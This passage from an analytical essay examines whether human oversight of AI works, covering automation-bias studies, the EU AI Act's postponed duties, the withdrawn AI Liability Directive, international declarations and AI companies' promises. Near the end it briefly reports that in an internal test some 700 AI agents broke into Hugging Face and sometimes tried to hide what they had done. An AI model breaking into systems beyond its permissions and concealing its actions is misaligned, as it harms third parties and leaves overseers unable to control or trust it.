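| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation making the decision | Protection from solely automated decisions and, where an exception applies, human review | Data protection authorities and courts |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The maker | Nothing directly; the overseer gets the powers | Market surveillance authorities |
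| AI Act, Article 26 | The organisation using the system | Notice that it is using the system | Market surveillance authorities |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | An explanation, but not a new decision | The person can ask, then complain to a market surveillance authority |

Anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, explains. Fines for most breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues (2024), in *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology*. (Legislators have since delayed the duties in Articles 14 and 26.)

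### Accuracy

Suppose the welfare office's AI system decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 wrong. Caseworkers catch and correct 40% of the errors, or 200 decisions. If they also overturn 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions, they create 285 new errors, and the total rises from 500 to 585. They reduce the total only if they overturn fewer than about 2.1% of the correct decisions. If a better system got only 100 claims wrong, the same caseworkers would have to overturn fewer than about 0.4%. As AI gets better, oversight therefore becomes harder to justify on grounds of accuracy unless the overseers improve too.

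The research Green reviewed suggests that most overseers would fail this test. People discounted good recommendations and followed bad ones, and they usually made the result worse when they departed from an algorithm's advice. Police officers in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. Green mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

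Most of those studies predate today's AI systems, but newer experiments have found similar problems. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The doctors were all trained in AI and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's suggestions. Half of them got error-free suggestions on six cases, while the other half got suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six. The healthcare newsletter AI-Rx reports average accuracy of 84.9% for the first group and 73.3% for the second. If the groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the second group's accuracy on the altered ones must have been about 23 points lower. Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measures the effect of wrong advice, and the doctors might still have done worse without AI.

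Pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample before seeing an AI system's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI system's side of the threshold 67 times, correctly in 29 cases and wrongly in 38. *Stuck on Suggestions* puts the rate of automation bias at about 7%, or 38 out of 560. This understates the risk, because the 560 include every case in which the AI system was right or the pathologist was already wrong, and in those cases the AI system could not have led the pathologist from a correct answer to a wrong one.

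An earlier experiment found a much larger effect. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The figures therefore show how far trust can mislead a specialist, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

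People can also fail to use good advice from an AI system. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In-Mind's research overview, *Human oversight of AI*, reports that a person and an AI system together rarely do better than the AI system alone.

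### Fairness

An overseer who reduces accuracy could still be worth having if she prevents discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an unusually large experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers prevent discrimination.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants", who added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. The applicants also received a loan that tripled in value, and chose how much to give back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system to predict who would be a good employee or borrower. The "generic" kind took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" kind used neither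 characteristic.

Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Some had no AI system, some had the fair one and some had the generic one. The researchers told them which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose did well.

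They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic system they discriminated against women instead. The generic system also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, an unwillingness to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Even when the AI system graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They would have earned more by always following the AI system, although this comparison overstates the system's advantage because the researchers had trained it on the same group of applicants. A system's bias can therefore affect people's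 decisions even when they ignore most of its advice.

*BiasLab* (2026) reports a hiring experiment in which people chose equally between groups without AI, but followed a racially biased AI system's preferences up to 90% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that how much people defer to machines seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether they have to answer for the result.

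Overseers can also add their own bias. Green cites studies of American judges who often overrode an algorithm's advice to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher to Black defendants than to white defendants with the same risk score.

The best evidence in favour of oversight comes from Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed how its recruiters found candidates for 58,765 jobs between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, an AI system offered a list of candidates, which recruiters could look through or skip to search more than 180,000 CVs themselves. Kaya and Bogers compared how often each method picked qualified women and qualified men. Recruiters working alone produced fairer lists than the AI system, and recruiters who looked at its list and then searched for themselves produced the fairest lists.

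The study covered real recruitment on a large scale, but it was not a randomised experiment. Recruiters chose when to look at the AI system's list, partly based on how hard the job was to fill, so differences between the jobs may explain some of the difference in results. Kaya also works for Jobindex. The company hides candidates' names, photos and gender from recruiters, which probably helped.

### Influence for the people affected

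The Joint Research Centre's applicants could not see or correct their grades. At Jobindex, candidates whom a recruiter contacted could say whether the job suited them, and the company used their answers to train its AI system. That gave them a little influence over future recommendations, but a woman who never appeared on a list had none. Neither these two experiments nor the medical ones measured whether people could change decisions about themselves.

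In principle, the right to human intervention under Article 22 of the GDPR gives people influence over automated decisions about them. Green objects that people must ask for help after the harm has happened, and that many lack the knowledge or means to do so. If an office wrongly refuses payments to 500 people and only 100 request a review, the other 400 go without their money even if the reviewer corrects every error in the cases reviewed. Those who do request a review may wait a long time for a decision.

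The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable consumers to challenge a decision effectively. An applicant could not do that if told only "The system gave you a low score because of your housing history", but could if told "We have you at an address you left in 2023", provided that someone then has to correct the error. Article 86 doesn't itself require anyone to reconsider a decision, so applicants have to look for a right to reconsideration in the GDPR or in national law on appeals.

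To check whether reviews give people influence, a regulator could request a review for half of the planted files that would test the housing office. Nobody seems to have done this for the rights in Article 22, so it is largely unknown whether those rights give people much influence.

### Why overseers fail

The evidence for lack of time as an explanation is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathologists under time pressure did not abandon correct answers more often, but when they did abandon them, their estimates seemed to be less accurate. Giving the housing clerk three minutes instead of 12 seconds would let her open each file, but she might still trust the ranking.

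She also needs something to check the ranking against. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify independently. Explanations don't reliably help, and sometimes make people trust a wrong answer more. After its experiment, the Joint Research Centre held interviews and workshops with 13 of the 1,411 professionals, and participants were concerned that they got no feedback on their own performance or the AI system's. Without that feedback, an overseer can't tell whether she overrides the system too often or too rarely.

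Formal authority may not be enough either. Participants in the same interviews said their role was to represent their employer, and they did not want to challenge its guidelines. A caseworker who can overrule a system on one claim usually cannot change the system, even if she sees it make the same mistake every day.

Overseeing an AI system also demands more skill than the job it replaced. Organisations adopt the system because it performs better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Green traces this problem to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote about the "ironies of automation" in 1983. She also noted that people lose skills they no longer practise. Today's experienced radiologists may therefore be better overseers than the trainees who replace them.

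When oversight fails, the overseer often takes the blame. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The technology's suppliers and the police chief blamed the officers. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", yet by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the suppliers, not the officers, had decided to use it. Governments can also promote an algorithm while playing down its influence. Green shows that Austria's employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it a mere "second opinion" when people criticised it.

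### The reply that better design would work

Defenders of oversight can accept most of this and answer that it is an argument only against bad oversight. They can say that tired clerks and untrained officers are a reason to improve oversight, just as surgeons operating without sleep are a reason to improve surgery rather than abandon it.

Some evidence supports human oversight rules. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that many experiments showing automation bias used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the result. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker bias or none. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, researchers could not tell from doctors' notes whether a chatbot had assisted the consultation. They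 take this as evidence that doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's output. But the notes would look the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, or if its output had only repeated what they already knew.

Expertise is only a partial answer, though. The radiologists and pathologists were also experts doing familiar work, and the doctors in Pakistan had training and could ignore the AI system altogether. Green reports that automation bias persists after training, and even when people are explicitly told to verify the output.

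Changing the task may help more than changing the person who does it. One promising method is to make people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. The pathologists did this and still switched wrongly from their first answers 38 times, but the record of those answers made the switches visible. Jobindex instead showed recruiters the AI system's list first. It may have mattered there that the recruiters had their own search to do, not just a list to approve. In an experiment on parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that explanations about fairness made decisions fairer.

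Telling people to disagree with the machine more often is a poor substitute for these methods. Some official guidance treats a decision as automated if the human almost always agrees with the system, and the SCHUFA judgment could encourage the same thinking. An office worried about Article 22 might then require its caseworkers to overrule the system in a fixed share of cases. If the system is right 99% of the time and a caseworker has to overrule it in 5% of cases, at least four of every five overrides will be mistakes.

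The defenders' reply can also become impossible to refute, because if every failure counts as a failure of design, no experiment could show that oversight doesn't work. In a policy brief on the AI Act, Walter (2023) avoids this by shifting the burden of proof, so that organisations should rely on human overseers only where someone has shown that such oversight prevents harm in that kind of case. Green would go further and require public agencies to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to have the justification publicly reviewed and approved before using the algorithm. A council might approve a justification that few members had read, but the people who chose the system would at least have put their names to it.

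The AI Act does not go that far, and finding a working override does not show an inspector how well people use it. Calero Valdez and colleagues, who study how people interact with computers, warned before the Act was final that its terms for oversight were underdefined and that regulators needed reliable assessment methods. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), which summarises the study by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, similarly calls individual oversight insufficient to prevent discrimination. It recommends clear guidelines on when to override, continuous monitoring of results, and giving overseers data on their own performance.

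A welfare office could test its caseworkers before relying on them to check AI recommendations. It might give them 400 old claims for which it knows the right answer, 40 of them with a wrong recommendation. If the caseworkers corrected 30 of the 40 and wrongly changed 5 of the other 360, their checks would reduce errors as long as the system's error rate in actual use was above about 1.8%. The office could also compare the results for different groups of applicants. If the caseworkers corrected only 8 and wrongly changed 12, the office should stop using them to check recommendations and have them hear appeals instead. An applicant who appeals can give them information that the system did not have, such as her new address.

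## What governments did when human-centred aims became costly

A welfare office has to pay to test whether its caseworkers can catch a machine's mistakes, and may then have to pay for better oversight. Governments faced similar costs on a larger scale in 2026, when the human oversight duties in the EU's AI Act were about to take effect, and they postponed most of those duties by sixteen months. Sceptics had predicted this, but governments that meant their original promise can also have reasons to delay.

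### Why institutions depart from their declared aims

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described "decoupling", in which an organisation separates what it formally declares from what it does day to day. They argued that organisations adopt many formal rules because outsiders expect them to, but that following every rule would often interfere with the work. Organisations therefore keep the rules, avoid inspecting too closely, and let staff carry on as before. For example, a welfare office could appoint a head of human oversight in good faith, but give her no staff and never ask how many decisions she has changed.

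Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell added a second kind of decoupling in 2012, in which an organisation follows its rule but the rule doesn't achieve its purpose. This happens when a caseworker checks every decision but can't spot the errors. An auditor can find the first kind by comparing the declaration with the budget, but needs test results to find the second.

Governments also make promises before anyone has to pay for them. A minister gets credit for a declaration on the day she signs it, but a successor may have to find the money. By then, the companies that would have to pay have had time to organise. Suppose a new duty would cost 20 companies €5 million each and be worth €20 each to 10 million people. The benefits are twice the costs, but each company has good reason to hire a lobbyist, while hardly anyone would campaign over €20. The economist Mancur Olson made the general argument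 in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

A government can also be sincere about its aims but lack the inspectors, technical standards or expertise to achieve them. Outsiders can mistake this for a loss of will.

### A game between two states

Competition between states can weaken protection of human oversight even if both governments value it. Suppose two states must each decide whether to protect oversight or relax the rules to attract AI companies. The first number in each pair is how good the outcome is for state A, and the second is how good it is for state B.

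| | B protects | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| **A protects** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A relaxes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B protects, A gets 3 by protecting and 4 by relaxing. If B relaxes, A gets 1 by protecting and 2 by relaxing. A therefore gains one point by relaxing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both relax and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had protected.

If a state that relaxes faces a penalty, p, relaxing is worth 4 − p when the other state protects and 2 − p when it doesn't. Protecting is therefore better in both cases if p is above 1. With a penalty of 1.5, A would get 2.5 from relaxing and 3 from protecting if the other state protects, or 0.5 and 1 if it doesn't. An uncertain penalty has to be larger. If a state that relaxes has only a one in four chance of being penalised, the penalty must be above 4 to have the same effect. A declaration with no penalty doesn't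 change the numbers in the table unless voters or other governments punish those who break it.

Real states make such choices repeatedly, which can help keep protections in place. If each state threatens to relax its protections for good once the other does, neither gains by relaxing first as long as each values next year's outcome at least half as much as this year's. But the threat works only if states can see each other relax protections, which is harder when a state understaffs a regulator than when it repeals a law.

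States also differ in size. Companies that want access to the EU's roughly 450 million consumers may follow its rules rather than leave, so the EU might get more than 1 point even if it alone protects people. Within a state, the extra point from relaxing protections may go to companies and the treasury, while the loss falls on people who apply for benefits.

A minister who wanted to relax the rules anyway can use foreign competition as an excuse, so it is worth checking whether the government's stated reasons would still apply if it had no rivals.

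### The liability law that the EU withdrew

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people claim damages for harm caused by AI. Suppose a recruitment system rejects a qualified man because of a fault in its design. To win damages, he would usually have to prove the fault and show that it led to his rejection, but the evidence is in the company's files. The directive would have let courts order AI providers to disclose evidence and, under certain conditions, presume that a fault had caused the harm, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced work programme including withdrawal of Artificial Intelligence liability directive*.

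The proposed AI Liability Directive moved slowly until 21 January 2025, when Axel Voss, who was responsible for it in the European Parliament, set out a timetable for adopting it by February 2026. Inside Global Tech's *The Future of the AI Liability Directive* (2025) reports that a six-week consultation opened on 3 February. Eight days later, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* quotes the Commission's explanation, which began "No foreseeable agreement". The Council of the EU's *Withdrawal of Commission proposals* (2025) records that the Commission approved the withdrawal in July and published it in October.

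The Commission announced its plan to withdraw the AI Liability Directive just after US Vice-President JD Vance had criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. In January the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU had also called for withdrawal, according to Mondaq's *Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) says that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but that the directive's prospects had not looked good even before the summit. The Parliament's internal market committee considered the directive premature and unnecessary, and wanted the committee in charge to propose rejecting it, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. But the Polish government, which was then chairing the Council's meetings, had been interested in continuing work on it.

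Lobbying may have helped to end the proposed AI liability directive, but the evidence doesn't show that it was decisive. The Commission's explanation is also weaker than it sounds, since it gave up on an agreement when the Parliament had only just begun consulting on one. ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reports that critics called the decision a "strategic mistake", while industry representatives hoped it would simplify a patchwork of rules.

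The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, still offers victims some help. It covers software and makes some claims easier to prove, but it deals with defective products that cause injury, property damage or loss of data, so it would not help the man who lost a job. The withdrawn directive would have let him act without waiting for a regulator.

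### The delay to the AI Act

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of changes to the AI Act. Parliament gave final approval on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on 29 June, and the regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before most duties for high-risk AI would have started to apply.

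| Rules | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and public benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on AI tools for making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
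| Enforcement of the rules on general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The first row includes the duties to design systems for human oversight, assign competent overseers and assess effects on fundamental rights. The recital on the delay doesn't mention the part of the Act that contains Article 86, the right to an explanation. But that right covers only high-risk systems, and legislators also postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so a company could argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

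Some systems will escape the duties for longer. The Act has a grace period for systems already on the market, and the recitals in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain how it works. If a supplier lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The later date therefore lets more systems in, and gives suppliers a reason to launch early and change little. (For systems meant for public authorities, the 2024 Act set a final deadline of August 2030.)

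Legislators explained the delay by saying that the technical standards for compliance and the national authorities that would enforce the rules were late, and that starting on time would have raised costs too much. The standards were indeed late. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission had asked for them by April 2025 and then by August 2025, and that the standards bodies missed both deadlines. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. The shortage of standards would have been a problem even if Europe had faced no competition.

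But the standards are optional. A company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the Act, and a company can also comply in another way if it accepts some legal risk. Governments therefore had to choose who would bear the consequences of their own delay. If the rules had started on time, companies would have been uncertain about what counts as an adequate override. Instead, people applying for jobs and benefits will wait another sixteen months before the systems used to assess them must have one. Legislators wrote that they were acting "without reducing the level of protection", but this can be true only of what the rules require once they apply, since applicants go without that protection during the delay.

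Civil society groups think the delay was a political choice. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), from a network of digital rights organisations, argues that the changes embolden industry lobbying and normalise reopening hard-won protections. Liberties, another rights group, attributes the delay to intense lobbying by large technology companies and governments, including those of the United States, Denmark and Germany. According to ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, the Commission invited mainly the private sector to its preparatory meetings and didn't properly justify the effects on fundamental rights. It also hadn't set up the advisory forum that the Act requires.

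ECNL's complaint about the meetings is the easiest of these to check and probably the most damaging, since it concerns who could influence a law about human agency. The claim that lobbying caused the delay is harder to establish. Companies wanted more time, but the standards really were missing, and either could have caused the delay.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, by contrast, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only delayed the requirements without fixing them. If she is right, companies will make the same complaints in 2027, and legislators will be tempted to postpone the requirements again.

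The final text is stricter in some places than the Commission's proposal. The Commission wanted to let companies use the Act's self-assessment clause without registering the system in a public database. The EU's data protection bodies objected that this would undermine accountability, as Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* reports. Legislators kept the registration duty but reduced the information companies have to supply. They also cut the proposed grace period for marking AI-generated content from six months to four.

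In other places the law is now weaker. Since February 2025, organisations had been required to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, which is a much easier requirement to meet. If an inspector found that a clerk didn't understand her system, her employer could still point to an online course as evidence of compliance. An independent guide, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, overlooks this change when it concludes that legislators rolled back nothing that was already in force.

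A second postponement after the standards are ready would be much stronger evidence of decoupling than this one, because the main excuse for delay would no longer apply.

### Exceptions in the Council of Europe's treaty

Governments can also exclude the most difficult cases from a commitment at the start. The Council of Europe's AI treaty covers public authorities and companies that act for them. For all other companies, Article 3 lets each state choose between applying the treaty's principles and taking "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. The clause was a compromise with countries, including the United States, that did not want the treaty to bind their companies directly.

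States also don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, although they must still respect international human rights law. The treaty doesn't cover national defence at all. It therefore covers the welfare office's AI system, but whether it covers a private employer's recruitment system depends on the state's choice, and an intelligence agency's watch list is probably exempt. Yet someone on a watch list may have less influence over what an AI system does to her than anyone else in these examples.

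Blaszczyk uses the treaty as his main example of human-centred slogans with little legal force. He groups it with soft law, which is a little unfair because it will bind the states that ratify it. But it has only two of the five ratifications it needs, so it doesn't bind anyone yet. The United States signed it in September 2024, under President Biden, but has not ratified it.

The EU will rely on the AI Act to apply the treaty to companies, so the Omnibus has also postponed much of what the treaty would require of them, without any amendment to the treaty.

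### "Human flourishing" in US policy

President Trump's executive order of 23 January 2025 made it national policy to sustain American dominance in AI "in order to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". It directed agencies to find and undo measures under President Biden's AI order that obstructed that policy. The order included no way to measure human flourishing and did not make anyone responsible for protecting it.

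The White House's AI Action Plan followed in July 2025. As Blaszczyk notes, it promised that AI would improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it". The plan supported retraining and research into AI's effects on jobs. But it gave workers no say in how employers use AI, and it did not forbid employers to replace all their workers with AI. The plan also recommended considering a state's AI rules when deciding whether to give the state federal money for AI.

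In December 2025 Trump went further and ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order singled out Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination, one of the few American laws that would have given people influence over automated decisions about them. The law, which Colorado's legislators had already postponed, included a right to appeal certain decisions and, where technically feasible, to have a person review them.

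The administration declared that American dominance in AI would make people flourish, then removed what it saw as obstacles to dominance. Its conduct fits its declaration, so this isn't quite decoupling. But "human flourishing" ruled nothing out, so no later decision could conflict with it.

The administration has been more demanding of its own agencies. An April 2025 memo from the White House budget office covers "high-impact" AI, which includes many systems that affect people's access to benefits. It required agencies, within a year, to test these systems, assess their effects, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, offer human review and a chance to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements, and people generally can't sue to enforce a memo. Still, the American deadline for human oversight of such systems fell in April 2026, twenty months before the EU's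 new one.

At the UN in September 2026, President Trump also rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). In the two-state game, this makes it less likely that any penalty will apply to the country where most leading AI companies are based.

### The Call for Control

The day before Trump spoke, Finland and Norway launched a joint statement on frontier models, the most capable AI models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) states that "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control."

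The signatories were 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore also signed. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the number of countries was 21 the next day. The United States, China, France, the United Kingdom, Japan and India were not on the list at the launch.

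The leaders made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and help countries in every region to get expertise.
- UN member states should explore creating an international institution to set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

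The leaders did not say who would make the testing mandatory, although most of them could propose a law at home. The institution is the most promising idea, because verification would help states see whether others had relaxed their rules. But governments would only "explore" it, and the leaders proposed no penalty for a state that relaxed its rules.

Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls made that week but asked for practical measures. He wants governments to license AI systems before companies develop and release them, make executives criminally liable for significant harm, halt the most dangerous research, and bar from their markets any company that fails basic safety requirements. His institute campaigns for such rules. Exclusion from a large market could make relaxing standards a bad choice, and a group that included Germany, Canada and Australia could impose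 it without American consent.

Some signatories had recently acted in ways that look inconsistent with the Call. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, signed it eight weeks after the Omnibus postponed the EU's human oversight duties. The leaders of Denmark and Germany also signed, and according to Liberties, both governments had lobbied for the delay.

They have a reasonable answer, because the Call is about frontier models and the delay affected AI in areas such as hiring and welfare. The EU had started enforcing its rules on general-purpose models, including frontier models, on schedule in August. But this also means the Call covers little of human agency, since it does nothing for people applying for jobs or benefits.

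### The Paris Declaration

Nine governments and nine companies signed the Paris Declaration on 9 November 2026, which the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Five of the governments had already backed the Call for Control in September. Again, neither the United States nor China signed.

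The Government of the Netherlands' published version of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) does not contain the words "human" or "agency". "Autonomy" appears once, in a list of risks, and refers to the growing autonomy of AI models.

Its commitments are nevertheless more concrete than those in the Call. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. Policymakers promise secure channels for whistleblowers to raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation. The signatories agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them.

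An observer could check whether a whistleblowing channel or repository exists. Other commitments leave more room for interpretation. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in a way "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could argue that it already does enough. Signatories also promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, which adds nothing in countries without such standards. The commitments include no deadlines or penalties.

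The commitment on liability is especially cautious. Policymakers "recognize the need" for legal frameworks that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. Three EU states signed this a year after the Commission formally withdrew a law that would have made it easier for individual victims to claim compensation.

The declaration is about keeping control of dangerous systems, and its shutdown promise leaves that control with the developers. The whistleblower channel does more for human agency because it lets an employee act when her company won't. The declaration never mentions human agency, but it may do more to support it than a text that explicitly endorses human control, if the governments build the channel.

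### The record against the three tests

| Measure | Can someone enforce it? | Can people observe failure? | Did it hold when it became costly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Liability Directive | Victims could have done so in court | Yes, case by case | No, the Commission withdrew it |
| AI Act's duties for high-risk uses | Regulators, from December 2027 | They can spot a missing override more easily than an ineffective overseer | Legislators postponed the duties but did not repeal them |
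| AI Act's new bans | Regulators, since 2 December 2026 | Yes, by testing the tools | Legislators accepted some cost, but enforcement has only just begun |
| Council of Europe treaty | National oversight bodies, once it is in force | It depends partly on what each state chooses for companies | States excluded many costly cases in advance |
| US order and Action Plan | Nobody, as far as flourishing is concerned | No | The aim never conflicted with anything |
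| US memo to federal agencies | The White House, within the government | Partly, if agencies publish their waivers | Agencies can waive the requirements |
| Call for Control | Nobody | Hardly, without deadlines | Too early to tell |
| Paris Declaration | Nobody | Yes for the repository and whistleblower channels, less so for the rest | Too early to tell |

The directive did best on the first two tests and failed the third completely. This could be a coincidence, but companies have the most reason to oppose a rule when people can enforce it and breaches are easy to prove. A government that wants such a rule should expect resistance, and it is a bad sign if a declaration meets none.

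### Costs that governments did accept

The Commission and national authorities began to enforce the AI Act and new transparency rules on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). The rules on AI models became enforceable the same day (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). These rules affect some of the world's richest companies, most of them American, and the US government had been criticising European regulation for well over a year. If legislators had postponed other rules only because of lobbying and foreign pressure, they would probably have postponed these too.

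The new bans cover apps built to "undress" people in photographs, which few politicians would defend. They also apply to a general image generator if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to make such pictures and its provider lacks reasonable safeguards, so providers will have to pay for filters and monitoring. Legislators acknowledged that the bans interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to do business. They justified these enforceable rules partly in human-centred terms, citing the victims' "human dignity, personal autonomy, integrity and private life".

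AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* warns that the bans should not distract from what the same deal delayed and weakened, and points out that using emotion recognition on migrants is still legal. This is a fair objection to the package but not to the bans. Migrants who face these systems at a border can't vote in the country that uses them.

The US Congress has also sometimes put people ahead of AI companies. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposal to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for up to ten years. Powerful figures in the technology industry supported the proposal, but state governors and attorneys general of both parties opposed it, as did child safety campaigners.

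In two older European cases, upholding human-centred aims meant that the government or the public lost a system they used. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI, which combined people's data from many agencies to look for welfare fraud, mainly in poor neighbourhoods. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because people could not find out how the system worked or check its results. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. Italians lost a popular service for about four weeks, until it returned with clearer information and a way for people to object to OpenAI using their data for training.

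The Dutch court and the Italian authority both relied on privacy law when they intervened, not on any statement about human-centred AI. They already had the power to stop a system, and they could identify people whose rights it affected.

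## What AI companies promise about human agency and what they do

OpenAI had to answer to the Italian authority because privacy law applied to ChatGPT. AI companies also make promises about human agency, most of which are not backed by law. Anyone relying on such a promise needs to know who can change it, who checks that it is kept, and whether the company has kept it when doing so was expensive.

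### The promises

On 23 September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the UN Security Council three principles for AI: people must remain at the centre of AI decision-making, the benefits of science and growth should be "by people and for people", and AI should empower individuals to realise their potential (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). These principles are so general that it is hard to think of a product that would clearly break them.

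Altman also took the firmer position that companies should not train models unless they can make a strong case that the models will stay under human control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). During an internal test in July, OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) puts the number of agents at roughly 700 and adds that they sometimes tried to hide what they had done. Either OpenAI had no strong case that these agents would stay under control, or its case was wrong.

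Five months before the UN meeting, Altman (2026) promised in *Our principles* to resist the concentration of power and to give users "the autonomy they need", as far as OpenAI reasonably can. He also wrote that OpenAI might at times have to trade some empowerment for resilience, and that it would be open about any change to its principles. This is candid, but it leaves OpenAI free to reduce users' autonomy as long as it explains the change.

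OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, puts OpenAI's rules first, then those of the developers who build products on the models, then users' wishes. Within those limits, a model should help people reach their own decisions and must not steer them towards an agenda of its own. Since 2025 the Model Spec has also stated that OpenAI will not allow anyone to use its models for mass surveillance or to undermine human autonomy.

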